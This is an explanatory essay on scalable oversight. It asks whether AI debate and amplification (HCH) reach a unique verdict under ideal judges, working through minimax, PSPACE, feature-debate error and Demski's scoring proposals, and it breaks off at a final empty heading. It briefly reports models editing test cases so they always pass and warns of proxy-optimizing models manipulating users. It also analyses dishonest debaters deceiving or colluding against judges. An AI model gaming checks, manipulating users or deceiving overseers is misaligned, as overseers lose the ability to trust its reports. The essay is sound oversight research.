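# Whether debate and amplification reach a single verdict under ideal judges

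## Debate, amplification and the ideal judge

Debate and amplification are procedures for getting trustworthy answers from an AI system when a question is too hard for a person to judge alone. In debate, two AI systems argue over the answer and a judge decides who wins. In amplification, the judge breaks the question into parts, hands the parts to AI assistants and combines their answers. Overlapping teams at OpenAI published both in 2018. Both belong to scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety research on how less capable overseers can supervise more capable systems.

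Debate and amplification both depend on the judge, and much of the theory assumes a judge better than any real person. This raises the questions of whether the procedure then settles on a single answer and whether another equally good judge would reach the same one. These questions are hard to state precisely because "ideal" and "unique" each have several meanings.

### Why a judge needs help

A developer who trains a model needs a signal that distinguishes good output from bad. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by where that signal comes from. A program can compute it for a game of Go, and a person can supply it for driving by watching. Neither method works for designing a city's transit system, because nobody can understand the whole design well enough to rate it, and waiting to see how the system performs provides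 new data only after ten years. The developer can use a proxy such as user satisfaction instead, but a model that optimizes hard for the proxy may learn to keep up appearances or manipulate the users.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a more current case, in which an AI agent carries out a whole social science research project. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and write up the most surprising one, and even an expert would struggle to catch this from the finished paper. Models do exploit weak checks. When trained to program in slightly misconfigured environments, they have edited the test cases so that the tests always pass.

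Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told the interviewer Daniel Filan that the aim is an overseer who knows everything the model knows, and who could therefore ask the model whether it is deceiving anyone. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more hopeful about debate than about controlling how a model generalises from weak supervision, because of debate's theoretical properties. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that debate and related methods might not scale to superhuman systems. The case for debate therefore depends heavily on theory, which in turn depends on assumptions about the judge.

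### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Two agents, typically copies of one model, play a zero-sum game in which each sees the question and states an answer. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge reads the question, answers and statements, then picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information.

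Each debater chooses which of the other's points to attack, so a debate follows one path through the tree of all possible arguments, and nobody divides the question up beforehand. In a debate about where to go on vacation, beaches, jet lag and the price of flights come up only if a debater expects them to change the result. One path can still be evidence about the whole tree, because a strong debater would have taken a better path if one existed. For the same reason, a debater may not change answers midway. If Alice proposes Alaska, her opponent proposes Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska.

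The debate ends when one side resigns because it sees nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. It doesn't end when the judge feels certain, since after the opening answers the judge may find Bali obviously right, having forgotten about the passport. The two agents may also agree from the start. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) notes that ties should be common between strong debaters if truth is the winning strategy, since whoever disputes a true answer loses.

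A single debate transcript is weak evidence because, as Barnes told Filan, a win supports the answer only if the loser raised all the relevant criticisms. Debate is mainly useful in training. Over many debates, the model should learn to give answers it can defend, and a user can then take its opening answer without running the rest of the debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether a weak judge assigns better reward labels for this training when it sees a debate than when it sees only the answer. Debate relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings.

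### Amplification

Amplification needs one AI system, which Christiano and colleagues call $X$, and one person, $H$, who coordinates copies of $X$. Suppose $H$ gets the holiday question. $H$ asks a copy of $X$ a sub-question, such as which climates the traveller enjoys. $H$ then asks others, which may depend on earlier answers, such as what flights to those places cost and whether the passport is ready. After a fixed number of sub-questions, $H$ writes an answer to the original question. The developers then train $X$ to predict the answers that $H$ and the copies of $X$ produce together, and repeat the cycle with the improved $X$.

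At first $X$ answers at random, so $H$ effectively works alone, and $X$ learns to copy the simple answers that $H$ can give unaided. $H$ can then use $X$'s simple answers to handle slightly harder questions, and $X$ learns to answer those too. If all goes well, $X$ ends up approximating an enormous team of copies of $H$. Theorists call the ideal version HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". It is a person who can consult a machine that gives the answers that same person would give with access to the same machine. To reduce $H$'s workload, a second model learns from recordings of $H$'s choices and takes over most of the job of splitting questions and combining answers.

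Amplification has no winner. It trains $X$ to give the answer that $H$ would give with help, and no outside score measures whether that answer is good. Comparing two transit designs requires deciding how much a cheaper system is worth to people with longer journeys, and $X$ learns $H$'s decision on this along with the facts. Which person plays $H$ may therefore matter a great deal.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and $X$ learned them almost as efficiently as when it was trained on the true answers. But a hand-written program filled the role of $H$, so the experiment shows that the training loop can work when questions are split correctly and doesn't test whether people can split real questions well.

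In amplification, an independent copy of $X$ with no stake in the outcome answers each sub-question, while in debate a debater with a position to defend answers it. The two procedures also differ in how deep they must go. If the judge can reliably compare any two destinations, a debate can find the best of any number in two statements, because Alice names a destination and Bob wins if he can name a better one. An amplification built on pairwise comparisons needs a number of levels that grows logarithmically with the number of destinations, so 1,024 destinations require ten levels.

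### Games and equilibria

Debate is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. A simpler one is matching pennies, in which Alice and Bob each lay down a coin hidden under a hand. Alice wins a pound from Bob if the faces match, and Bob wins a pound from Alice if they differ.

The value of a zero-sum game is the result that each side can guarantee itself, whatever the other does. If $u(s,t)$ is Alice's average gain when she plays strategy $s$ and Bob plays $t$, the value is the number

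$$\max_s \min_t u(s,t) = \min_t \max_s u(s,t).$$

The value of matching pennies is zero. Alice can guarantee that she breaks even on average by tossing her coin, and Bob can stop her from doing better by tossing his. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has a value if the players may randomise.

Three kinds of equilibrium come up in the literature on debate.

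- A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by departing alone. In matching pennies, both players tossing fair coins is one.
- In a dominant-strategy equilibrium, each player has a strategy that does at least as well as any alternative whatever the others do. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bidding what the object is worth to you is such a strategy.
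- In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first, expecting the other to see the commitment and make the best reply. If Alice must lay her penny face up before Bob chooses, Bob wins every time.

The difference affects what a debate protocol can guarantee. Li and colleagues designed one in which honesty is a dominant strategy, so the honest debater wins with high probability against any opponent. They contrast it with an earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, which has a Stackelberg guarantee. For each dishonest strategy of Alice's, Bob has a winning strategy, but it may depend on hers in a complicated way. The face-up pennies show how much weaker this is, since each face Alice can show has a winning reply but no single reply wins against both. Li and colleagues also consider dominant strategies much easier to reach in training.

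### Three meanings of "ideal"

One kind of ideal judge is the person imagined in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, who has learned to avoid their biases, has access to all the world's knowledge and can think for as long as they like. The article considers defining the right answer as the one this person would give. Philosophers call the end state of this thinking reflective equilibrium. The article doubts whether the idea is well defined for actual humans, whose moral judgments come from a messy mixture of processes with no purely rational core.

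An exact judge instead has ordinary limits but makes no mistakes within them. Irving and colleagues use this kind of judge in their complexity theory, where they replace the human with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question). Such a judge is like an amateur at a Go match who could never find the best move but always counts the final score correctly. On the holiday question, an exact judge may know nothing about passport offices and still follow each short argument without error.

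The remaining meaning is consistency, where the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. Theorists represent such a judge as a judgment oracle, a function $\mathcal{O}: \{0,1\}^n \to \{0,1\}$ that takes a question written as $n$ bits and returns one bit, yes or no. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses both this oracle and a stochastic one, which draws a fresh random answer each time. If a stochastic judge would call a contract clause clear seven times in ten, a single query could return either answer. A computation that returns this judge's reply still decides the question under one of the paper's definitions, which requires the probability of a yes to be above two thirds for a yes verdict and below one third for a no. Under the same definition, a clause the judge would call clear half the time gets no verdict.

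A judge can have some of these properties and lack others. A perfectly consistent judge may give the same false answer every time, such as that no passport ever arrives in under two months. A judge with unlimited time and knowledge may find Bali and Hawaii equally good and toss a coin, giving different answers on different days without making a mistake.

According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgment as a black-box oracle, which the debaters and the judge can query but not look inside. Proofs of this kind need the oracle's answers to behave in a regular way, but they don't need the oracle to be wise. In the contract example of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, human judgment even defines correctness, so there is no independent standard by which the oracle could be wrong.

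### Four questions about a unique verdict

"Does it converge to a unique verdict?" can mean four things, and an affirmative answer to one doesn't carry over to the next.

Uniqueness for one judge comes first. Fix the judge and the rules, and ask whether optimal play leaves exactly one answer standing. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, give a precise version for yes-or-no questions. A proposer and a responder alternate for $n$ rounds, with statements $p^1, r^1, \dots, p^n, r^n$, and the judge $v$ turns the question $x$ and the transcript into a label. The judge is valid if for every $x$ there is exactly one label $y$ such that

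$$\exists p^1\, \forall r^1 \cdots \exists p^n\, \forall r^n \;\; v(x, p^1, r^1, \dots, p^n, r^n) = y.$$

With a valid judge, the proposer can establish exactly one of the two answers to a question against every possible response. A valid judge therefore determines one answer to each question by definition.

Consistency alone doesn't make a judge valid. The proposer can establish both yes and no if the judge always believes the first speaker, and neither if the judge always believes the last. Both games have a value, because we can say in advance who will win, but neither gives a single answer. The definition also concerns only what the best play could achieve. Lechner and colleagues stress that debaters may be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists.

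Even if the judge fixes one answer under each set of rules, that answer may still depend on who speaks first, how someone words the question, or the order in which the parts come up. Suppose a judge compares destinations two at a time and always prefers Bali to Alaska, Alaska to Ohio, and Ohio to Bali. An amplification that compares Alaska with Ohio and then compares the winner with Bali returns Bali. One that starts with Ohio and Bali returns Alaska, and one that starts with Bali and Alaska returns Ohio.

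Whether different judges agree is a separate question. "Where should I go?" means something different for each person who asks it, so to compare judges, let the question be where Eve should go. Two friends know everything about Eve and the destinations, and neither has circular preferences. One gives more weight to rest and the other to novelty, so the first says Bali by every route and the second says Alaska by every route. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expects disagreements like this about which actions are good to persist between individuals and cultures, even at reflective equilibrium. But different judges can also validate the same answers, as Lechner and colleagues point out. In another case, one friend might accept Bob's word about the expedited passport while the other insists on seeing the receipt. If Bob can produce it, both will answer Bali.

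A single verdict can still be wrong. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, watch a coin land where no judge can see it, and every judge says "heads" when neither debater can show the coin. Each judge then has one verdict, reaches it by every route, and agrees with all the other judges, but the verdict is wrong half the time. Irving and colleagues use the hidden coin to argue that debate is useless where the judge can check nothing. Real debates can also leave a judge less accurate. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The fall may be due to chance (p = .068), and neither model is an ideal judge in any of the three senses.

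The inference holds in reverse when a question has exactly one correct answer that doesn't depend on who is judging. If every ideal judge reaches that answer by every route, each has a single verdict and they all agree. But the reverse inference fails when the judge's own considered opinion defines correctness, as with contracts. Two courts that read the same comma differently could each have a single verdict that doesn't depend on the route and is correct by that court's own standard, and the two verdicts would still conflict.

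## The view that optimal debate has a single verdict

The argument for a single verdict treats debate as a finite, zero-sum game. A debate has a limited number of statements, and the debaters choose each one from a finite set, such as all sentences under some length. If the judge is also a fixed function of the transcript, the rules and the judge together determine the result of perfect play, just as the rules of noughts and crosses determine that perfect play ends in a draw. Real debaters may play badly, but that doesn't change the result of perfect play.

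### Working back from the judge's decision

To find the result of perfect play, start at the end. Write $V(h)$ for the best result Alice can secure once the debate has reached a point $h$, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. When no statements remain, $V(h)$ is the judge's decision. One statement earlier, the next speaker can look through every transcript they could still produce and pick the one they like best. Alice picks the highest value and Bob the lowest:

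$$V(h)=\begin{cases}\max_m V(hm) & \text{if Alice speaks next}\\ \min_m V(hm) & \text{if Bob speaks next,}\end{cases}$$

where $hm$ is the debate so far with the statement $m$ added. Repeating this step leads back to the opening, and $V$ at the opening is the value of the debate. There is only one such number, because each step takes the largest or smallest entry in a finite list. Neither debater needs to toss a coin, as in matching pennies, since each hears everything the other has said before replying.

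All equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same result, even if there are many optimal strategies. Bob might, for example, have ten equally good ways to refute a false claim. To prove this, let $u$ be Alice's payoff, and suppose that $(s,t)$ and $(s',t')$ are both Nash equilibria. Alice can't gain by switching from $s$ to $s'$ against $t$, so $u(s,t)\ge u(s',t)$. Bob can't gain by switching from $t'$ to $t$ against $s'$, so $u(s',t)\ge u(s',t')$. Hence $u(s,t)\ge u(s',t')$, and the same argument with the two equilibria swapped gives the reverse, so the payoffs are equal. Two developers who trained quite different models to optimal play before the same judge would therefore see the same side win.

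For a yes-or-no question with assigned sides, this value is already a verdict. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) assign one debater to argue for "no" and the other for "yes". Whatever fixed function the judge computes, exactly one debater has a winning strategy, because the condition for one to have it is the negation of the condition for the other. Consistency is therefore enough for a single verdict when sides are assigned, but not when the first speaker may defend either answer. The function can still be foolish. For example, a judge who always believes the last speaker gives a single verdict on every question, but that verdict depends only on which side speaks last.

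### When several answers tie

In the holiday debate, Alice and Bob choose their own answers, and the value of the game alone no longer determines the verdict. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) splits such a debate into an answering phase, in which both debaters name an answer simultaneously, and an argument phase. Perfect debaters know how the argument over any pair of answers would end, so the answering phase reduces to a table of results. If the speaking order is random and the rules treat both sides alike, Alice would gain as much by defending Bali against Alaska as she would lose by defending Alaska against Bali. A symmetric zero-sum game like this has the value zero whichever destination is best, so the verdict has to come from the answers that optimal debaters choose.

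If the judge has one clear favourite, both debaters name it. If the judge ranks Bali and Hawaii equal first, both are optimal answers, and the verdict depends on which one the debaters name. If the judge has circular preferences among Bali, Alaska and Ohio, the answering phase works like rock, paper, scissors. The game still has a single value and a single equilibrium, but in that equilibrium each debater names each destination a third of the time, so the answer is random.

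A wide range of answers can also tie when the judge reasons carefully and has no odd preferences. In Kovařík and Carey's feature debate, the debaters reveal true facts about the world one at a time, and the judge updates on each by the rules of probability. Each debater does better the closer their own answer is to the judge's final estimate and the further their opponent's answer is from it.

Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up. The judge thinks each switch independently has a 10% chance of being up. In fact both are up, so the lamp is off. Alice and Bob can see the switches, and each must state the probability that the lamp is on. Each may then reveal one fact, which can be the position of a switch or something irrelevant, such as the colour of the wall. The judge will put the probability that the lamp is on at 18% after seeing neither switch, 90% after seeing one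 that is up, and 0% after seeing both.

If the last speaker wants a high estimate, the debate ends at 90%, because they can make sure the judge sees exactly one switch. If the last speaker wants a low estimate, the first speaker's best move is to reveal something irrelevant, and the debate ends at 18%. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those from 18% to 90%. The correct answer, 0%, loses to 18% whoever speaks last. If each debater could reveal two facts, either could show both switches, and 0% would be the only optimal answer.

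When two debaters give different answers within such a range, whoever speaks last gains the distance between the answers, and the random speaking order evens this out. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating this advantage as a warning sign. If swapping the order of speakers changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth, because some optimal answer must be wrong by at least half the width of the range.

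### Debate and PSPACE

The main theoretical result of Irving and colleagues is that debate can settle far more questions than the judge could answer alone. If it could not, a single verdict would be of little use. They assume an exact judge limited to polynomial time and debaters with unlimited computing power. They prove that for any question in the class PSPACE, there is such a judge for whom optimal debate gives the right answer.

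PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The algorithm has no time limit and can reuse memory, so it may run for an exponential number of steps. One such problem is working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Another is simulating a physical system for an exponentially long time, provided a description of the system at any one moment stays reasonably short.

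Irving and colleagues reach PSPACE by adding statements to the debate. A judge who works alone can answer the questions in P, those that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. A judge who hears one statement from Alice can answer the questions in NP, because Alice can supply a solution for the judge to check. If Bob may then reply, Alice needs a statement that wins against every possible reply. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the condition for her to win, and a debate whose length grows polynomially with the size of the question lets the judge answer every question in PSPACE. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than P, though nobody has proved that the two differ.

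A small formula shows how the debate works. Each of $x$, $y$ and $z$ is either true or false, $\exists$ means "there is a choice of", $\forall$ means "for every choice of", and the question is whether this statement holds:

$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\exists z\;\;(x\text{ or }y)\text{ and }(y\text{ or }z)\text{ and }(\text{not }y\text{ or not }z).$$

Alice argues that it does, and Bob argues that it doesn't. Alice chooses $x$, then Bob chooses $y$, then Alice chooses $z$. The judge substitutes these values and checks whether all three brackets are true. To work backwards, we first find Alice's best choice of $z$ for each possible pair of $x$ and $y$.

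| Alice's $x$ | Bob's $y$ | Alice's best $z$ | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | Alice |
| true | false | true | Alice |
| false | true | false | Alice |
| false | false | either | Bob, since the first bracket is false |

If Alice opens with "false", Bob replies "false" and wins. If she opens with "true", she wins whatever Bob says, by giving $z$ the opposite value to his $y$. So the value of the debate is a win for Alice, and the verdict is that the statement holds. Bob's two replies to her best opening are both optimal, since he loses with either. The order of the choices matters, because if Alice had to choose $z$ before Bob chose $y$, Bob could win by copying her choice, which would make the second or third bracket false.

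With three variables, the judge could check all eight combinations. With a hundred variables there are more than $10^{30}$ combinations, but the debaters still produce only one list of a hundred values for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues complete their proof with the standard theorem of complexity theory that any question in PSPACE can be written as an alternating formula like this one, with a number of choices that grows polynomially.

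They also give an example with claims that people might want to check. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 16. The answer is six, but Alice says seven. She must then divide her total between the two halves of the range, and she claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the second claim, because only 11 and 13 are prime there. Alice splits that range too, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again challenges the second claim. After two more rounds Alice has to claim that 15 is prime, and the judge sees that it's 3 times 5. Because Alice's total was false, at least one of her two claims had to be false at every split, and Bob only had to challenge a false one each time. If she had said six, she could have split the total truthfully, leaving Bob no false claim to challenge. Four splits are enough for 16 numbers, and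 a hundred are enough for $2^{100}$.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that the judge needs to read very little of the debate. Suppose the question is what a circuit of 1,024 logic gates outputs on a given input. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob either accepts her list or points to one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 13 bits: 10 for Bob's choice and three for the values of that gate and its two inputs. The same method extends to everything debate can efficiently decide, and the number of bits grows only as the logarithm of the question's length.

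The halving method works only if each claim is definitely true or false. Irving and colleagues point out that it fails for a simulation with random noise, because Alice could choose the noise so that each step looks plausible while the final state is extremely unlikely. Fixing the random numbers in advance, as part of the question, restores a definite answer, but they doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game. They call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy. They don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE, and take the result to mean that the judge's feedback need not be what limits the system.

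### Play that is only near the optimum

Both the minimax argument and the PSPACE theorem concern perfect play, which no practical system will achieve, so the practical question is how debaters behave near the optimum. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters would still try to be honest and convincing, and would sometimes miss an argument without setting out to mislead. They concede that this hope is far from a solid argument. They also expect this behaviour to depend heavily on the judge's instructions, especially on how much the judge rewards making a better argument compared with exposing a flaw.

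The prime-counting debate shows why their doubt is reasonable. Suppose Alice claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15, and Bob, who otherwise plays perfectly, challenges the first claim, which is true. Alice can then defend it honestly to the end and win with a false total, so Bob's one mistake reverses the verdict. In a debate with a hundred splits, a Bob who picks the right half 99% of the time will trace a false claim to the end in only about 37% of debates. The minimax argument doesn't rule this out, because it fixes the payoff when both sides play perfectly but doesn't limit how far the answer can move when one of them makes a mistake. The problem gets worse when debaters have limited computing power and one of them can hide an error where the other can't find it.

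Even if optimal debate has a single verdict, training may not find good play. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then lose to an agent that has started lying again. Training against a pool of earlier opponents can sometimes prevent this, but they know of no theory that guarantees stable convergence in self-play. Drawing on learning theory, Lechner and colleagues point out that most proofs about debate assume the debaters already know how the judge decides, whereas a model in training has to learn this from the judge's decisions, without ever seeing the true answers.

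### A single verdict that is wrong

A debate can have exactly one optimal answer and still mislead, even when nobody makes a mistake. The clearest demonstration is a second model by Kovařík and Carey, in which arguments are independent pieces of evidence for or against a claim, like the pros and cons of buying a car.

The model measures belief in log-odds. If a claim has probability $p$, its log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so an even chance is 0, positive numbers mean the claim is more likely than not, and negative numbers mean the opposite. This scale is convenient because the effects of independent pieces of evidence add. Evidence that is $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false adds 1 to the log-odds, whatever the judge has already heard.

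Each debater therefore has an obvious best strategy, which is to present the strongest evidence for their own side. The order of speaking makes no difference to the sum, so the two bounds that were 18% and 90% in the lamp example now coincide. If each side can make $N$ arguments, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to give the answer with log-odds

$$p_0 + E_N^{+} - E_N^{-},$$

where $p_0$ is the judge's starting belief, and $E_N^{+}$ and $E_N^{-}$ are the total strengths of the $N$ best arguments for and against.

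Suppose the question is whether Eve's passport will arrive in time for her holiday, and the judge starts at 0, an even chance. The evidence that it will is the passport office's published schedule, which counts for +2, and a clerk's assurance, which counts for +1. The evidence that it won't is four reports, each from a different traveller whose passport came late and each counting for −1. Each side may present two arguments.

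Whoever argues that the passport will arrive in time presents the schedule and the assurance, for a total of +3. Whoever argues against presents two of the late travellers, for a total of −2. The debate ends at $0+3-2=+1$, a probability of about 0.73, so the unique optimal answer is that the passport will probably arrive in time. But all six pieces of evidence together give $0+3-4=-1$, a probability of about 0.27. Kovařík and Carey call the distance between the outcome of a debate and the true answer the debate error, which here is 0.46.

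Honesty doesn't help in this case. If Bob answers 0.27 and Alice answers 0.73, and both then present their best two arguments, the judge ends at 0.73 and Bob loses. He knows about the two remaining travellers but has no turns left to mention them.

The judge in this model is ideal in that they know the correct prior probabilities and add up the evidence without error. But they have limited patience and treat the facts they hear as if nobody had selected them. A shrewder judge might suspect that Bob has more reports like the two he presented, but the transcript wouldn't show whether he had two more or none, and the right answer depends on that.

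Irving and colleagues saw a similar failure in their own experiment. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, saw the whole image, named the digits they would argue for, and took turns revealing pixels. They searched 10,000 possible continuations before each move to approximate optimal play. The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, and the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. Debate therefore helped a great deal, but on about one image in nine the liar could still persuade the judge of some false digit. Imperfect search may explain part of this. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, which suggests that the liar was exploiting particular weaknesses in this judge.

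### Demski's many equilibria

The argument for a single value depends on the game being zero-sum. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski proposes dropping this condition to make honesty the better choice at every step. He assumes that every bad argument has a defeater, an explanation that would show the judge what is wrong with it. The judge scores each statement as it comes. A debater gains 1 point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous statement decisively, and the other debater loses 2. Conceding scores nothing.

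In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. The first AI suggests a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office instead. This convinces the judge, so the second AI gains 1 and the first loses 2. The first AI replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that everyone at the office is too health-conscious for doughnuts. This convinces the judge again, and the second AI concedes. Each debater ends with a total of −1.

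The larger penalty is meant to stop a losing debater from lying to recover. Let $p$ be the chance that the debate ends immediately after any given statement. A debater who makes a false but convincing reply gains 1 point, but loses the penalty if the debate continues and the opponent exposes the lie. With a penalty of 1, the expected gain from lying is $1-(1-p)=p$, which is small but always positive. With a penalty of 2, it is $1-2(1-p)=2p-1$, which is negative as long as the debate usually continues. Honesty is then the best response to an opponent who exposes every lie and concedes to every truth, so there is an equilibrium in which both debaters are honest.

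Demski accepts that the honest equilibrium may not be the only one. Perhaps every argument, even a true one, has some reply that convinces the judge at first. Suppose Alice opens with a lie and Bob considers exposing it. He gains 1 point if he does, but then loses 2 if Alice answers with another convincing lie. If she can do that with probability $r$, his expected gain is $1-2r$, so he should stay silent whenever $r$ is more than one half. There can therefore also be equilibria in which the first debater says something false and the second lets it stand. Each time one debater defeats the other, their combined score falls by 1 point, which gives both a reason not to challenge each other's claims.

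This is consistent with the minimax theorem, which never applied to games of this kind, but it shows how much the case for a single verdict depends on the scoring. Irving and colleagues had already warned against rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, since they could collude on claims that sound consistent but are false. Demski quotes a related objection from Vojtěch Kovařík, who imagines a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but would have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if confusion counts as a draw, but not if it counts as a loss for both sides.

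Demski also worries about the judge, and this worry applies to zero-sum debate as well. Suppose training has worked, and the first speaker now nearly always tells the truth. A judge who knows this and reports their honest opinion will believe the first speaker and discount the second speaker's attacks as probable lies. If the second speaker does catch a false statement, the judge may take it for a slip that doesn't affect the main answer. The first speaker then has little reason to stay careful. A distrustful judge, by contrast, ends the prime-counting debate having learned that 15 isn't prime and having otherwise heard only unverified claims, which isn't enough to work out how many primes there are below 16.

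The PSPACE theorem avoids this difficulty by giving the judge a rule that Alice loses if her claims lead to a false one. At the optimum, this rule gives the right answer because a false total always leads Alice to a claim that the judge can refute. But this isn't yet true early in training, and Demski is reluctant to make judges treat claims as trustworthy when they mostly aren't.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued in the comments on the essay that Demski's own assumption already makes honesty an equilibrium in a zero-sum debate. If every dishonest argument has a defeater that honest debaters can find, they can always answer a lie. A dishonest opponent may keep arguing after being beaten, but doesn't win by doing so. If every line of argument also ends before the debate does, the liar eventually has no convincing reply, and honesty is then the only equilibrium.

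Shah's second point was that if every argument has a convincing reply, no way of scoring the judge's decisions can make honesty the only equilibrium. Nothing in the game would distinguish a true statement from a false one, since each would lead to another reply in the same way. For any honest policy, there would be an equivalent one that sometimes lied. Changing the payoffs to +1 and −2 doesn't fix this, and it may also make Bob afraid to expose a lie.

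Demski largely agreed, and added a note to the essay conceding that he had given little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring. He still thought it cautious to assume that a clever enough opponent could find a convincing reply to anything. He hoped instead that training would help, since false replies might be harder to find than true ones even if both always exist. He also still disagreed with Shah on one point about zero-sum debate. Shah's argument requires Bob to attack Alice's reasoning, but the rules might let Bob build his own case instead. Asked what 2 + 2 is, Bob could say that it's 5 because 2 + 3 is 6, then defend that with another false sum, and so on forever. Shah preferred rules that make each side address the other's argument.

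Shah's argument about scoring seems stronger to me, but zero-sum debate still has a version of the same problem. Suppose every argument has a convincing reply and the debate stops at a random moment. Whoever speaks last wins, so each side has roughly an even chance whatever answer it defends. The game still has one value, as the minimax theorem requires, but every answer is optimal, so there are again many equilibria, all with the same value. A useful single verdict therefore depends on assuming that some true arguments have no reply the judge would find convincing.

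Lechner and colleagues also give a newer reason to consider debaters who work together. They construct cases in which opposed debaters can never learn the right answers from an unfamiliar judge, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. However, their cooperating debaters share the goal of making as few mistakes as possible, and a developer who can't see the true answers can't directly reward that. The result shows that opposition can slow learning, but it doesn't remove the danger of collusion.

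### One fixed judge

These arguments for a single verdict all treat the judge as one fixed function, such as the algorithm in the PSPACE theorem or the oracle in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Kovařík and Carey recommend treating the judge as a setting of the game that helps determine the legal answers and payoffs, rather than as a player. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model, the judge's function completely determines the function that the debate decides.

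Changing the judge can therefore change the verdict. Suppose a second judge hears the debate about $x$, $y$ and $z$, and takes "or" to mean "one or the other but not both". Bob now wins by copying Alice's first choice, because "$x$ or $y$" is false for this judge whenever the two are the same. The second judge is as consistent as the first and checks each bracket just as exactly. Each judge's debate has a single value and a single verdict, but the verdict is yes with the first judge and no with the second. The minimax theorem applies to each debate separately, so it gives no reason to expect the two judges to agree.

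## The view that amplification defines a single verdict

Amplification has no opposing sides, so the minimax theorem doesn't apply to it. Any single verdict must come from the definition of HCH, the ideal that the training approximates. That definition is circular. A circular definition can pick out one thing, several things or nothing, just as the equation $x = 5 - x$ has one solution, $x = x$ has many and $x = x + 1$ has none.

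### Enlightened judgment

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) describes a person, Hugh, who can consult a machine that imitates him perfectly. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this arrangement, HCH, the best way he knows to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he adds that it has plenty of problems.

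HCH removes only one human limit, the total time available for a question. Many copies of Hugh can share the work, but each copy keeps his usual biases and knows only what Hugh knows. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets a broader aim of oversight as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons behind an AI's output and could reflect without limit on the right decision. HCH is one form this reflection might take.

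According to Lechner and colleagues, work on scalable oversight treats our true preferences as a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, which an AI can work out easily but people can work out only with difficulty. If the inputs are states of the world, $f$ might return the one action we want taken in each. HCH can serve as $f$ only if it returns one answer to each question.

Nobody can build a perfect imitation of Hugh, so Christiano also defines three versions that are closer to something a developer could build.

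- For a prediction algorithm $P$, HCH$^P$ is $P$'s prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCH$^P$.
- For a reinforcement learning algorithm $A$, max-HCH$^A$ is the output $A$ produces when it maximises the rating of a human who has consulted max-HCH$^A$.
- For a prediction market, HCH$^{\text{market}}$ is the market's prediction of what a human will say after consulting HCH$^{\text{market}}$.

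All three definitions are circular too, so each raises the question of uniqueness. HCH$^P$ is different from $P$'s prediction of what the ideal HCH would say. HCH$^P$ generally predicts less well, but it's easier to implement. None of the three can be more capable than the algorithm or market inside it. Christiano suspects that the reinforcement learning version can match its algorithm and that the other two fall short. He expects a trade-off between capability and reflecting the human's interests, with a more guarded human making the system less capable but more likely to reflect those interests.

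### What the definition leaves open

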